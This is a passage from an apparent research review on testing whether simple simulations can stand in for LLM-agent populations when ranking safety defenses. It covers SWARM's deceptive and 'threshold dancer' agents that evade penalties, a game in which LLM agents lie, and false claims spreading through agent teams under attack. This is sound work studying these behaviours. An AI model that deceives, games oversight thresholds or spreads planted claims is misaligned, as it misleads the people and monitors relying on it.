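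The combined projections were more reliable than those of individual models. Their 95 percent ranges, which should have contained the actual number of cases 95 percent of the time, did so 79 percent of the time, compared with a median of 40 percent for individual models. They were less successful at predicting whether numbers would rise, stay flat or fall. They were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing, and predicted only 24 percent of the increases.

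These results concern the size and direction of the epidemic. Howerton and colleagues point out that a decision about an intervention depends on the difference between scenarios with and without it, and that they did not evaluate such differences. For measures such as distancing and masks, they could not find suitable data to determine which scenario was closest to reality.

Part of the difficulty is that a place can follow only one policy at a time. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a critique of governments' reliance on models, argues that once a government adopted a policy, nobody could test the projection of what would have happened without it. It adds that modelers typically did not project what would happen with the policy either. The reopening study avoided this second problem by projecting both closure and reopening, so it could use the 84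 counties. The first problem remains, because nobody can observe how many people would have died in a closed county if it had reopened. Counties that did reopen offer a comparison, but they may have differed in many other ways.

Researchers who study LLM agents can avoid this problem, because they can run the same population both with and without a defense.

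## Economic simulations: which facts test a model of behavior

Like epidemiologists, economists cannot rerun history under a different policy, and they have spent decades working out how to test agent-based models against the history that did occur. Most of their models represent people and firms by simple rules, and economists compare the results with data from real economies. Since 2023, researchers have also used LLM agents to represent households, which allows a comparison of LLM agents with people. A 2026 reanalysis replaced those agents with simple rules again, which allows an indirect comparison of simple rules with LLM agents.

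### Reproducing stylized facts

The most common test is whether a model reproduces stylized facts, which are broad regularities in data from many places and periods. Two examples are Okun's law (unemployment tends to fall when output grows quickly) and the Phillips curve (wages and prices tend to rise faster when unemployment is low).

*Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) describes the usual procedure. The modeler chooses the facts to explain and writes rules that stay close to the evidence on how real households and firms behave. The modeler then runs the simulation many times at each parameter setting, discards every setting that fails to reproduce the facts, and studies the remaining settings to find out what causes those facts.

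A follow-up review, *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* by Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), grades models by how closely they match data. A level 0 model is a caricature. Level 1 requires qualitative agreement with large-scale patterns, level 2 requires numerical agreement with them, and level 3 requires numerical agreement with the behavior of individual agents. Journals generally expect at least level 1. Level 3 is hard to reach in economics because data on individual decisions are scarce, but a researcher can ask an LLM agent thousands of questions for very little money.

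### Many settings can fit the same facts

A model that reproduces a stylized fact may do so for the wrong reason. Windrum and colleagues point out that many combinations of parameters can, in principle, produce identical output, and that a model with enough adjustable parameters may be able to produce any result. Nelson and Winter's well-known 1982 model, in which firms search for better techniques by trial and error, reproduces the historical paths of output, capital, labor and wages, but so do conventional growth models with quite different assumptions. More general facts are weaker tests because more parameter settings reproduce them, so matching them rules out fewer settings.

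They suggest requiring a model to match many facts at once and testing the agents' individual rules as well as the totals. In a footnote, Windrum and colleagues also report a reviewer's more practical standard for policy questions, under which validation succeeds if every model that fits the data gives the same answer. Applied to defenses for LLM agents, this would mean keeping all the parameter settings that match the measurements, ranking the defenses under each, and checking whether the same one always comes first. If it does, we can choose a defense without knowing which setting is right. The standard cannot detect a mistake that all the models share, such as the omission of secret burials from the Ebola models.

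A model can also be tested by comparing its causal relations with those estimated from real data. In a test described by Fagiolo and colleagues, Guerini and Moneta estimated which economic variables influence which others, first in US data from 1959 to 2014 and then in the output of an agent-based model. Depending on the estimation method, the model had the right sign for 65 to 80 percent of the relations, and the right sign and size for 59 to 73 percent. Guessing would get about half the signs right. Fagiolo and colleagues argue that such a match supports policy advice better than matching stylized facts does, which is reasonable, since a policy works by changing causes. But the causal relations in the real data are also estimates that rest on assumptions.

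### Estimation and forecasts

Economists increasingly use formal methods to estimate parameters. In the method of simulated moments, the modeler picks summary numbers, or moments, such as average growth and the variance of inflation. A computer then runs the model at many settings to find the one whose moments best match the data. Fagiolo and colleagues list three drawbacks: the search is only approximate, the choice of moments is arbitrary and can change the estimates, and each setting needs many runs.

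Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the parameters and update it with the data. They can use the whole distribution of the data instead of a few moments, but they need even more computing. If the data contain little information about a parameter, the estimate mostly reflects the starting distribution, so these methods do not solve the problem of many settings fitting equally well.

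Forecasting is a harder test because it is a form of validation. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review, gives most credit to a model by Poledna and colleagues that represented the Austrian economy at full scale and competed with standard statistical and economic models. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) added a housing market and more detailed lending, and used Bayesian methods to fit the model to each of the 38 OECD countries, most of them rich, with one simulated agent for every 1,000 real ones.

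The new model forecast GDP, inflation, investment, and household and government consumption over three years. In 33 of the 38 countries, its errors for all five were lower than those of Poledna's model and of a simple formula that predicts each value from the previous one. A direct statistical comparison was less one-sided, favoring the new model over Poledna's in 65 percent of the cases.

A much simpler model can also forecast well under the right conditions. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, Jaraiz (2026) simulated about 2,000 workers, using the same behavioral rules for every country and little data beyond one table of what each industry buys from the others. The average error for Austrian growth from 2011 to 2019 was 1.22 percentage points. In five years without a crisis, it was 0.42 points, slightly better than the best professional forecaster's 0.48. This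 implies an average error of about 2.2 points in the other four years. The same rules overestimated growth by 3.7 points in Germany and 2.76 in France.

The Austrian result shows that a model can forecast calm years accurately even though nobody fitted its rules to Austrian behavior. But two models with equally good forecasts could still predict different effects for a tax cut, as the HIV models did for the campaign in Yaoundé.

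### EconAgent: a language model in every household

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 households over 20 years, using the language model GPT-3.5 to make each household's work and spending decisions. Every month, a prompt described the household's age, job, expected wage, taxes and savings, along with prices and the interest rate. GPT-3.5 returned two numbers between 0 and 1. The first was willingness to work, which the program used as the probability that the household worked that month, and the second was the share of its money to spend on essential goods.

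Ordinary equations determine the rest of the simulation. There are no firms, and each working household produces 168 hours' worth of goods a month. Wages and prices rise when demand exceeds the stock of goods and fall when it does not, by random amounts that tend to be larger when the imbalance is larger. Once a year, a bank resets the interest rate according to inflation and unemployment. Unemployment is the share of households that do not work, although every household has a job offer every month.

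The simulated economy looked plausible. After the third year, inflation stayed between −5 and 5 percent, and unemployment mostly between 2 and 12 percent. Unemployment was negatively correlated with wage inflation (−0.619), consistent with the Phillips curve, and unemployment growth was negatively correlated with output growth (−0.918), consistent with Okun's law. When the team put household rules from two older agent-based models into the same market, the Phillips curve had the wrong sign. This comparison may be unfair, because those rules were designed for more complex markets.

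The team also tested one outside shock by adding a sentence to the prompts saying that the government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Simulated unemployment jumped, as real unemployment had in the United States. The match may be due to data leakage, since GPT-3.5's training data very likely included reports of the real jump. Li, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to stylized facts and that EconAgent would need to respond more realistically to small policy changes before anyone could use it to choose policies.

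### A law that holds when households flip coins

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) rebuilt EconAgent's market and checked whether households with no economic behavior would produce the published correlations. Households that flipped a coin each month to decide whether to work produced an Okun correlation of −0.998, stronger than the published one.

Output rises when unemployment falls in EconAgent because both are calculated from the number of working households. Real output is that number times 168 hours, valued at a fixed price, and unemployment is the number of households not working. If the number at work rises from 90 to 95 out of 100 households, unemployment falls from 10 to 5 percent and output rises by 5.6 percent, regardless of why the households decided to work. The published correlation is probably weaker because it uses the percentage change in unemployment. Two more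 workers cut unemployment by half if it starts at 4 percent and by a fifth if it starts at 10 percent, while output rises by about 2 percent in both cases.

Okun's law in EconAgent is not evidence about GPT-3.5, because the simulation produces it automatically. In a real economy it is not automatic, since output also depends on machinery, hours and productivity. A simulation of harmful messages could have the same problem. If every message is either blocked or delivered, the two shares will be perfectly negatively correlated however the agents behave.

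The Phillips curve is a better test because wages in EconAgent depend on the balance between supply and demand for goods, not directly on employment. Itkin first wrote rules by hand and fitted a small statistical model to the decisions they produced. When the rules made households more willing to work as prices rose, the simulated correlation was −0.57 ± 0.14, close to the published −0.619. The correlation disappeared when the rules left out that tendency.

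Li, Gao and colleagues had instead attributed the curve to households spending less when unemployment is high. In Itkin's trials, a mechanism that worked through spending could not push the correlation below about −0.43, while one that worked through willingness to work could push it to −0.80. Either mechanism could therefore have produced a published correlation of −0.3, which is the problem Windrum and colleagues describe. A second fact, such as whether households spend a larger share of their money when unemployment is high, could distinguish the two.

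### From LLM agents to twelve numbers

Itkin's larger aim was to replace LLM agents with surrogates that a laptop could simulate in any number. The first task is to note what each agent perceives, which may be a figure for the whole population, information shared within a community, or only its neighbors' behavior. Five steps follow.

1. Screen the outcome. Simulate agents without behavior, such as the coin flippers, and reject any outcome that they reproduce.
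2. Elicit real decisions. Put the simulation's own prompts to an LLM in a range of situations and record a few hundred to a few thousand answers.
3. Fit a small surrogate to the answers. The one for EconAgent has two equations with six parameters each, one for work and one for spending. Apart from a constant, the inputs are three facts about the household's situation, the interest rate and a signal of inflation.
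4. Predict the error. Use the fitted equations and the note on perception to estimate how far the surrogate will be off, and whether the error will shrink as the population grows.
5. Run at scale. Simulate populations of increasing size, then compare the outcome with the published result and the errors with the prediction.

The third step uses only individual decisions, not the Phillips curve, so the curve that emerges in the fifth step is a real validation. Fully calibrating a simulation against real model runs requires more than this, but eliciting decisions is cheap. Itkin paid $0.44 for 3,000 decisions from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek and $0.67 for 6,000.

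The table shows the Phillips correlations for 100 surrogate households. Itkin varied whether the prompt asked the DeepSeek model to reason before answering and whether it described inflation in plain or dramatic language. The surrogate received the same inflation figure in all four cases.

| Prompt | Plain language | Dramatic language |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer directly | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Reason first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

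Reasoning made the correlation strongly negative under both wordings. The value of −0.66 is close to EconAgent's −0.619, but related models given the same kind of prompt produced −0.78 and −0.84, so the match is partly luck. The correlation also depends on population size, and in one version it strengthened from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500.

The comparison is also indirect, because the surrogates imitate a DeepSeek model while the published figure came from GPT-3.5. Itkin acknowledges that the strongest test, matching a published result with the same model that produced it, has not yet been done. A direct test would use one LLM for both the surrogate and a full population of LLM agents.

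Itkin applied the method to seven other published simulations. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 LLM agents, news of a party had reached 13 residents. The surrogates spread it to 7 residents when each had four acquaintances, about 11 with six, and 19 with ten. Smallville's real acquaintance network was unavailable, so the near match with six acquaintances depends on a plausible guess about that network.

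In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, the surrogate traders followed trends and copied their peers as the LLM agents did, but the simulation failed to reproduce the frequent extreme price movements of real markets until Itkin increased how strongly each trade moved the price. A simulation with accurate agents can therefore still produce unrealistic results if it misrepresents their surroundings, such as how prices respond to trades.

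### Why averaging can fail

The simplest surrogate for a whole population is a single average agent that receives the average signal. This works well if every agent sees the same inflation rate, because chance differences between agents cancel out and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents.

Averaging over agents gives the wrong prediction when they perceive different things and respond nonlinearly. Suppose, in an invented population, that 90 percent of agents work when they perceive a signal of 0, 95 percent when they perceive +1, and 75 percent when they perceive −1. The true signal is 0, but half the agents misread it as +1 and half as −1. The average perception is still 0, so a prediction based on it is that 90 percent will work. The actual share is halfway between 95 and 75, or 85 percent. Misreading the signal as −1 lowers the share working by more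 than misreading it as +1 raises it, and enlarging the population does not remove the error.

Itkin derives a formula for the error that remains, called the error floor:

error floor ≈ ½ × |*A*″| × σ²

Here *A* is the population's average response to a signal, *A*″ is its curvature at the true signal, and σ² is the variance of what the agents perceive. In the example, the curvature is 95 − 2 × 90 + 75 = −10 points and the variance is 1, so the floor is 5 points, exactly the gap between 90 and 85.

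The rest of the error is chance. Its typical size is |*A*′|σ/√*N*, where *A*′ is the slope of the response, and it equals the floor when the population reaches

*N*\* ≈ 4*A*′² / (*A*″²σ²)

At *N*\*, the error is only about 17 percent above the floor, so adding more agents barely reduces it. The invented population has a slope of 10 points, which gives an *N*\* of 4.

For the rules fitted to the DeepSeek model, the spending response was almost a straight line, and *N*\* was about 25,000. The work response leveled off sharply, which gave an *N*\* of about 29. The error for the work response stayed at 0.018 (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 100 to 3,200 agents.

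These figures describe simulated agents to whom Itkin gave random misperceptions of a chosen size. Nobody measured how much real LLM agents' perceptions differ. The floor for work contradicted the earlier prediction that private misperceptions would average away. The explanation, curvature, came afterwards, although it then accounted for a second result without further fitting. *N*\* is only a rough guide, since reading it directly from the simulated errors gave about 140 for the work response instead of 29.

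Misperceptions that agents share are harder to average away. If everyone in a community receives the same wrong signal, 10,000 agents in five communities have only five independent errors among them. Adding communities reduces the error, but adding agents to each one does not. Using a separate average agent for each community largely solves the problem. Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of decisions from models by five developers, and this pattern held in 12 of them.

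### No test of a policy ranking

Neither EconAgent nor its reanalysis tests a ranking of policies, because neither ran several policies on both LLM households and surrogates. Kendall's tau and top-choice regret therefore can't be calculated. Itkin examines aggregate outcomes, such as a correlation or the reach of a piece of news, and how the surrogate's error changes with population size.

If the error is the same with and without an intervention, it cancels out of the effect size. The error floor therefore suggests that rankings are at risk when an intervention changes what agents perceive. Suppose the government in the invented example publishes a reliable figure. Everyone then correctly perceives a signal of 0, and the share of agents at work rises from 85 to 90 percent. A simulation built on the average agent, who already perceived 0, would show no effect and might rank a useful policy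 last. A simulation could underrate a shared warning to a population of LLM agents in the same way.

Interventions that change the agents' instructions are also a problem for surrogates. Asking the DeepSeek model to reason first changed the Phillips correlation by 0.30 even with plain wording, so a surrogate fitted under one prompt may be wrong under another. Researchers would have to collect new decisions from the model for each prompt to rank defenses that rewrite prompts.

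A surrogate also responds only to its inputs. Li, Gao and colleagues found that the tax a household had paid significantly affected its willingness to work in 60 of the 100 households, and that the payment it received from redistributed taxes did so in 65. A surrogate for ranking tax policies would therefore need to take both as inputs, and would need decisions elicited at the tax rates being compared.

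## Governance rules tested on scripted agents and on LLM agents

Several projects published in 2026 can run the same simulated world with either LLM agents or scripted agents that follow simple rules, which allows the most direct comparison of the two. To test a ranking, researchers would have to apply the same set of interventions to both kinds of agents and measure every effect, and each of these projects does part of this.

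### How SWARM scores scripted agents

SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is the software that Aiersilan and Savitt used for their tests of taxes and audits. Its agents propose tasks or deals to each other, and their conduct depends on their type:

- Honest agents do good work that rarely needs correction.
- Opportunistic agents pursue short-term gain, and the quality of their work varies.
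- Deceptive agents make almost no real progress but look good on other measures.
- Adversarial agents try to cause harm. An adaptive version behaves well for a while after a penalty, then starts again.
- Cautious agents deal only with partners that have a clean record.
- Threshold dancers behave just well enough to avoid a penalty.

The program scores each interaction on four signals: progress on the task, the amount of rework, the results of checks, and the partner's engagement. Progress has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, giving a combined score *v* between −1 and 1. A formula turns this score into *p*, the estimated probability that the interaction is beneficial:

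*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*v*))

The probability that an interaction is beneficial, *p*, can range from 0.12 to 0.88. In the baseline scenario, a beneficial interaction gives the two agents 2 points and a harmful one subtracts 1, so an interaction with *p* = 0.7 has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points to them. It also causes an expected 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points of harm to others, which the agents ignore unless a rule counts it against their payoffs. Toxicity is the average of 1 − *p* over all accepted interactions, and welfare is the total of the agents' payoffs.

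### Five levers and their effects

Aiersilan and Savitt varied five rules, which they call levers. A transaction tax takes a share of each interaction, and random audits impose fines for violations. A circuit breaker temporarily freezes agents whose toxicity exceeds a threshold. Reputation decay shrinks every agent's accumulated reputation at regular intervals. The fifth lever makes agents bear some or all of the harm they cause.

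The paper reports simulations of seven scenarios with different mixtures of agents and rules, using five random seeds for each. Welfare was 181 in the baseline scenario, which had no governance, and 108 under strict governance, a loss of 40 percent. Toxicity was 0.300 in both, and the paper concludes that strict governance reduced welfare without improving safety.

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the strict scenario also had an additional opportunistic agent, an adversarial agent, and larger payoffs and harms. Strict governance may have improved safety by keeping toxicity at 0.300 despite the worse agents.

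The paper's tests of single levers are more informative. Four of them started from the strict scenario and varied one lever while the others stayed on. For each of these tests, the table compares a setting at or near the strict one with the weakest setting tested.

| Lever | Stronger setting | Weakest setting | Welfare lost | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Circuit breaker | Freeze above 0.35 | Freeze above 0.80 | 38.5 | −0.027 |
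| Transaction tax | 10% | None | 27.7 | +0.006 |
| Reputation decay | 10% per period | None | 8.2 | +0.007 |
| Audits | 25% of interactions | None | 3.4 | +0.001 |

Only the circuit breaker reduced toxicity. The other three levers changed it by no more than the usual variation between seeds (about 0.01), so their order is uncertain. The circuit breaker's rank depended on its threshold. At a threshold of 0.20, it raised toxicity to 0.335, compared with 0.327 at the weakest setting, and welfare fell to 38.

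The scripts largely explain this ranking. Scripted agents do not adapt, so taxes and audits cannot improve their work. A circuit breaker can still change average quality because it changes which agents take part. Taxes and audits could rank higher with LLM agents.

In a separate set of runs, making agents bear the harm they cause had no effect on toxicity, which stayed at 0.315. Welfare fell from +262 when agents bore none of the harm to −67 when they bore all of it, or about 33 points for each additional 10 percent. The decline was linear because the agents didn't change their behavior in response to the charge, so welfare at every level could have been calculated from a single run.

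The figure of −67 also counts the harm twice, because each of the two agents in an interaction pays for all of it. When each paid half, welfare was still positive, at +97. The fall from +262 to +97 is not a loss to society either, because the harm already existed and the agents had not been paying for it.

The charge appears much more effective when scripted agents can adapt. In a supplementary experiment, combining the full charge with an adjustable standard for accepting interactions cut toxicity by 34 percent. A ranking based only on agents with fixed scripts could therefore place a useful defense last.

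Adaptation can also weaken a defense. In the scenario with threshold dancers, welfare reached 355, the highest of the seven, but toxicity was 0.353.

*SWARM*, the software's documentation (Savitt, 2026), describes collusion detection as the critical lever, based on 11 scenarios. Neither the five levers in the table nor the harm tests included collusion detection, so these results cannot confirm that ranking.

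### SWARM with LLM agents

Aiersilan and Savitt state that the governance mechanisms transfer to LLM agents without modification. They support this with three experiments, all using models from 2024:

- Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, made 305 proposals, eight times as many as scripted agents. Payoffs were nearly the same, at 0.544 and 0.551.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in 54 episodes that tested whether adversarial instructions made their behavior worse. None of 19 comparisons was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.
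- GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned down about 73 of 80 opportunities to trade in a market with deceptive agents.

None of these experiments compares a lever's effect on LLM agents with its effect on scripted ones, so they don't test the size or order of the effects. They show that the same software can score both kinds of agents and apply its rules to them. The paper reports that a 15 percent tax reduced welfare from 165 to 140, but it does not attribute this result to LLM agents.

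The experiments suggest that effect sizes would differ. If a tax costs the same amount per interaction, agents that trade eight times as often will lose about eight times as much in total. The ranking would stay the same if the cost of every lever grew by the same factor. GPT-4o mini agents, however, traded less often than the scripted agents, and a tax applies to few trades when agents reject nine in ten.

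The scoring may also be less accurate for LLM agents. Claude agents instructed to prioritize safety received slightly higher toxicity scores because the program scored their cautious language as uncooperative. A defense that made agents more careful could therefore appear harmful.

### Changing the scoring weights

Because every SWARM result depends on the scoring weights, Aiersilan and Savitt tried three sets, in which task progress counted for 25, 40 or 80 percent. The average *p* of honest agents rose from 0.68 to 0.74 and then 0.87, while that of adversarial agents fell from 0.15 to 0.10 and then 0.03. (The last two values are inconsistent with the published formula, which cannot produce a *p* below 0.12.)

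The paper concludes that absolute scores change with the weights but that the tradeoffs between safety and welfare are stable. The test supports only the first claim, because it rescored just two types of agents, the easiest two to tell apart, and did not rerun any lever.

Deceptive agents would have been a harder case. Such an agent could make no progress but never need rework, pass every check and have the highest engagement score. The formula would give it a toxicity of 0.18 if all four signals counted equally and 0.40 if progress counted for 80 percent. A circuit breaker set at 0.35 would freeze the agent only in the second case, so the weights could change the effect of the one lever that reduced toxicity.

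### Private benchmarks in two versions of a market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of an intervention in two versions of a simulation, one with scripted agents and one with LLM agents. Both simulate a market with six AI developers, a regulator, four types of funders and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The developers, regulator and funders follow simple rules in the scripted version, while LLMs make their decisions in the other. Customers follow rules in both.

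The intervention concerns benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI developers compete. Developers can tailor their models to a public benchmark, so evaluators sometimes keep the questions private. The outcome is the gap between a model's benchmark score and the satisfaction of customers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark tests.

Making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of them in the LLM version and nine in the rule-based version. The gap changed in the same direction in both versions for 12 benchmarks, and the changes on the remaining one were very small. The main LLM runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ten seeds per condition, and the rule-based runs used 50 seeds per condition. A few runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave a similar pattern.

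Most of this agreement probably comes from the scoring, which is the same in both versions. Each benchmark weights six abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and in this simulation a private benchmark weights them differently from its public version. The gap can therefore change even if the AI models do not. For example, the private version of a clinical benchmark gives less weight to knowledge and more to reasoning, which the simulated models are better at, so scores rise but customer satisfaction does not.

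In the rule-based runs, this change in scoring accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the effect. Dave and colleagues did not calculate this share for the LLM runs. If it is similar there, replacing the rules with LLMs had little chance of changing the result, because the swap affects only how the market's members act.

The new weights and the models' initial abilities don't fully explain the agreement between the rules and the LLMs, because applying the weights to those abilities gives the wrong direction for three of the 13 benchmarks. The correct directions for those three emerge only after developers have invested for many rounds, so the rules and the LLMs must have developed the models in broadly similar ways.

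The choice of whose satisfaction to measure mattered more than the choice between scripted and LLM agents. When Dave and colleagues measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed direction.

The study also tested intermediate mixtures of public and private benchmarks. With both scripted and LLM agents, the gap generally shrank as the benchmarks became more private, where it was large to begin with. These tests compare different levels of one intervention, much as the COVID-19 study compared longer and shorter workplace closures, so they do not show that different kinds of interventions would rank in the same order with both kinds of agents.

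In a second experiment, the evaluator became a company that charged developers for submissions, let them keep their best score from several attempts and gave paying developers early information about new benchmarks. These changes may have had opposite effects with scripted agents and LLM agents. An index of market concentration, which equals 1 when one company has the whole market, rose by 0.041 with scripted agents and fell by 0.029 with LLM agents.

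If both changes are real and the goal is less concentration, the new business model ranks below leaving the market alone in one version and above it in the other. But the LLM result comes from only two seeds, and the rule-based result could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.20). The index also varied from 0.29 to 0.53 in three ordinary runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Dave and colleagues say their simulation can show the direction and order of effects, and they make no claims about size. This limit is reasonable, but their experiments leave open whether the effects would fall in the same order with rule-based agents as with LLM agents. A larger test would be affordable, since an LLM run costs $1 to $2, though that is about a thousand times as much as a rule-based run.

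### A game in which only LLM agents receive the intervention

The sustainability game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* has 20 players who build industry and armies, attack their neighbors and draw on a shared biosphere. Everyone loses if the biosphere runs out. The LLM agents ran on GPT-5 mini and were falsely told that green industry could restore the biosphere. Each rule-based agent had ten fixed numbers that determined what it produced and when it attacked.

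The interventions changed what the LLM agents could read or say. Among agents that announced their planned attacks, a record of each neighbor's past honesty increased the share of the biosphere left at the end from 40 to 54 percent. Explicit permission to lie had a smaller effect, increasing it to 46 percent, and the two together increased it to 61 percent.

The rule-based agents cannot produce a ranking to compare with that of the LLM agents, because they do not read messages or remember who lied. The researchers instead ran many randomly chosen sets of rules and kept the 1 percent that best matched the LLM runs. These rule sets reproduced the general course of resource use and the rate of attacks, but not the effects of particular prompts. The match is a result of calibration, since the researchers selected the rules for their fit.

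The paper is inconsistent about the effect of another intervention, telling agents how much of the biosphere remains. According to the abstract, this reduces depletion. In the detailed results, however, agents who started with a large biosphere left 57 percent of it when they had this information and 73 percent when they did not. A small biosphere ran out either way.

### Classic models rerun with LLM agents

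*SocioVerse2* compared simple rules with LLM agents more broadly. The researchers took ten classic agent-based models, including Schelling's segregation model and models of rumors and crowd evacuation, and replaced the rules with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B. They scored each LLM run by how closely its outcomes matched the average of ten rule-based runs, with 1 as a perfect match.

The three LLMs averaged between 0.885 and 0.900, compared with 0.911 for individual rule-based runs, so replacing the rules with an LLM added little to the normal variation. The match was weaker in some simulations, particularly a prisoner's dilemma tournament, in which pairs of players choose whether to cooperate. The tournament used fixed strategies, so any mistake by an LLM counted as a deviation.

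Simulations can reach the same final outcome by different paths. In Schelling's model, LLM agents that received only the numbers used by the original rule were all satisfied by step 12. When the prompt also described moving costs and patience, they reached the same segregated pattern at step 18. Comparing the two runs at step 12 would have shown a difference that was gone by the end.

The ten models support the use of simple rules to represent LLM agents in similar settings, but they do not test interventions.

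### No direct ranking test found

A brief literature search found no study that ranks the same defenses in both a stylized simulation and real model runs, though it could have missed one.

Some studies test governance rules only on LLM agents. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adds a sentence stating a rule to every agent's profile and compares the outcome with matched runs without the sentence. It ranks the rules by their average effect divided by how much the effect varies between setups, then resamples the setups to check whether the order changes. A rule that reliably adds 5 points can therefore rank above one that adds 10 on average but varies widely.

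*CAMO* (2026) tests whether a simpler model can identify effective interventions in two simulations with LLM agents, including Smallville. The simpler model is a diagram of causes and effects learned from data, not a stylized simulation. Some competing methods put an effective intervention first but ranked the others less well, so they would do better on top-choice regret than on Kendall's tau.

*The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026) tests a new system of points for good behavior on LLM agents in a simulated epidemic. The new system reduced the peak share of infected agents from about 50 to 30 percent. The share of agents in quarantine eventually reached similar levels under the old and new systems, but agents stayed in quarantine longer under the new one. A stylized simulation that represented only the peak share of agents in quarantine, and not how long they stayed, could miss most of the reduction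 in peak infections.

SWARM would be convenient for a direct test because its levers already run on both kinds of agents. Researchers would need to switch each lever on and off in the same population, first with scripted agents and then with LLM agents, while keeping the payoffs the same.

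## Errors and unsafe plans spreading through LLM agents

The basic epidemic model seems well suited to harm that passes from one AI agent to another, and researchers have begun to fit similar equations to real model runs. These studies compare simple rules with LLM agents. Other studies use only LLM agents to measure how readily they adopt an unsafe plan or how well various defenses work. These LLM-only studies matter because a simulation can reproduce the right ranking only if the ranking is stable across real runs.

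### An equation for a spreading claim

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a small team a false claim and tracked how many others came to rely on it. They used six popular software frameworks for running teams of LLM agents. The claim reached every agent in five of the frameworks, even in teams with a reviewer, and 89 percent of agents on average in the sixth.

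The paper counts an agent as having adopted a claim if the agent's output implies the claim or depends on it. For example, an agent that writes code for the wrong version of a program has adopted the claim that the project requires that version, even if it never says so. Mentioning a claim to reject it does not count. Coverage is the average share of agents that have adopted the claim.

The model gives each agent *i* a probability *s*ᵢ of having adopted the claim, and updates it every round:

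*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here δ is the decay rate, the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The spread rate β is the chance that one adopting agent passes the claim to an agent that reads its messages. The product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads two adopters has a 60 percent chance (1 − 0.63²) of adopting the claim in that round. An agent that drops the claim can adopt it again, unlike a recovered member in the basic epidemic model.

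While adopters are still rare, the equation simplifies, and coverage grows if

βρ(*A*) > δ

*A* is a table of which agents read which others. Its spectral radius, ρ(*A*), is the factor by which the number of possible routes for a message multiplies with each step in the long run. In a mesh of five agents, everyone reads everyone else, so a message can go to four others at every step and ρ(*A*) is 4. In a star of five, the central agent can reach the four others, but each of them can reach only the center. The number of routes therefore quadruples every two steps, and ρ(*A*) is 2. In a one-way chain of five, a message can travel at most four steps, so ρ(*A*) is 0.

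Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to runs with five agents on four networks. The layered network is a chain with some links running backward.

| Network | β | δ | Final coverage | Typical error of the fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 3 points |
| Layered, with side links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% | 7 points |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% | 3 points |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 points |

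The growth condition is correct for the mesh, where βρ(*A*) is 1.48, and for the star, where it is 1.34. It fails for the chain, where βρ(*A*) is 0 and the claim should have faded but reached 92 percent of the agents. The condition describes growth over many steps, and a claim needs only four to travel the whole chain. Someone who used the condition to rank networks by risk would have called the chain safe. The paper describes it as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

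### Fitting a curve and predicting one

The small errors in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because each fit started from the coverage after the first round and adjusted two numbers to match just four averages, one for each remaining round over 20 trials. The fitted values were not tested on runs left out of the fit. The "claim" in these trials was a meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as an adopter if its output contained the exact string. An agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, so these values of β measure copying more than belief.

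The fitted values of β also differ too much between networks for a value from one to be used in another. Starting from a single adopter in the five-agent mesh, the mesh's own β of 0.37 gives a predicted coverage of about 50 percent after one round, while the chain's β of 0.92 gives 94 percent.

β can differ even between frameworks with the same type of network. When Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to logs of realistic attacks, β was 0.99 and 0.59 for the two frameworks arranged as chains, and 0.47 and 0.22 for the two arranged as stars. At the end, 99.7 percent of the results from one star contained the false claim, compared with 42 percent from the other. These fits were also looser, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

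One possible reason the networks differ is that an agent in the mesh reads four others, while an agent in the chain reads only one. If each message has less influence when an agent reads more of them, β will be lower in the mesh. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this kind of dependence directly. They told an agent running on Mistral 7B, a small open model, how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated each combination of numbers 200 times.

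Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number of its contacts who had shared it and its total number of contacts. An agent shared a post at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Neither a fixed chance per contact nor a fixed fraction of contacts can describe this behavior.

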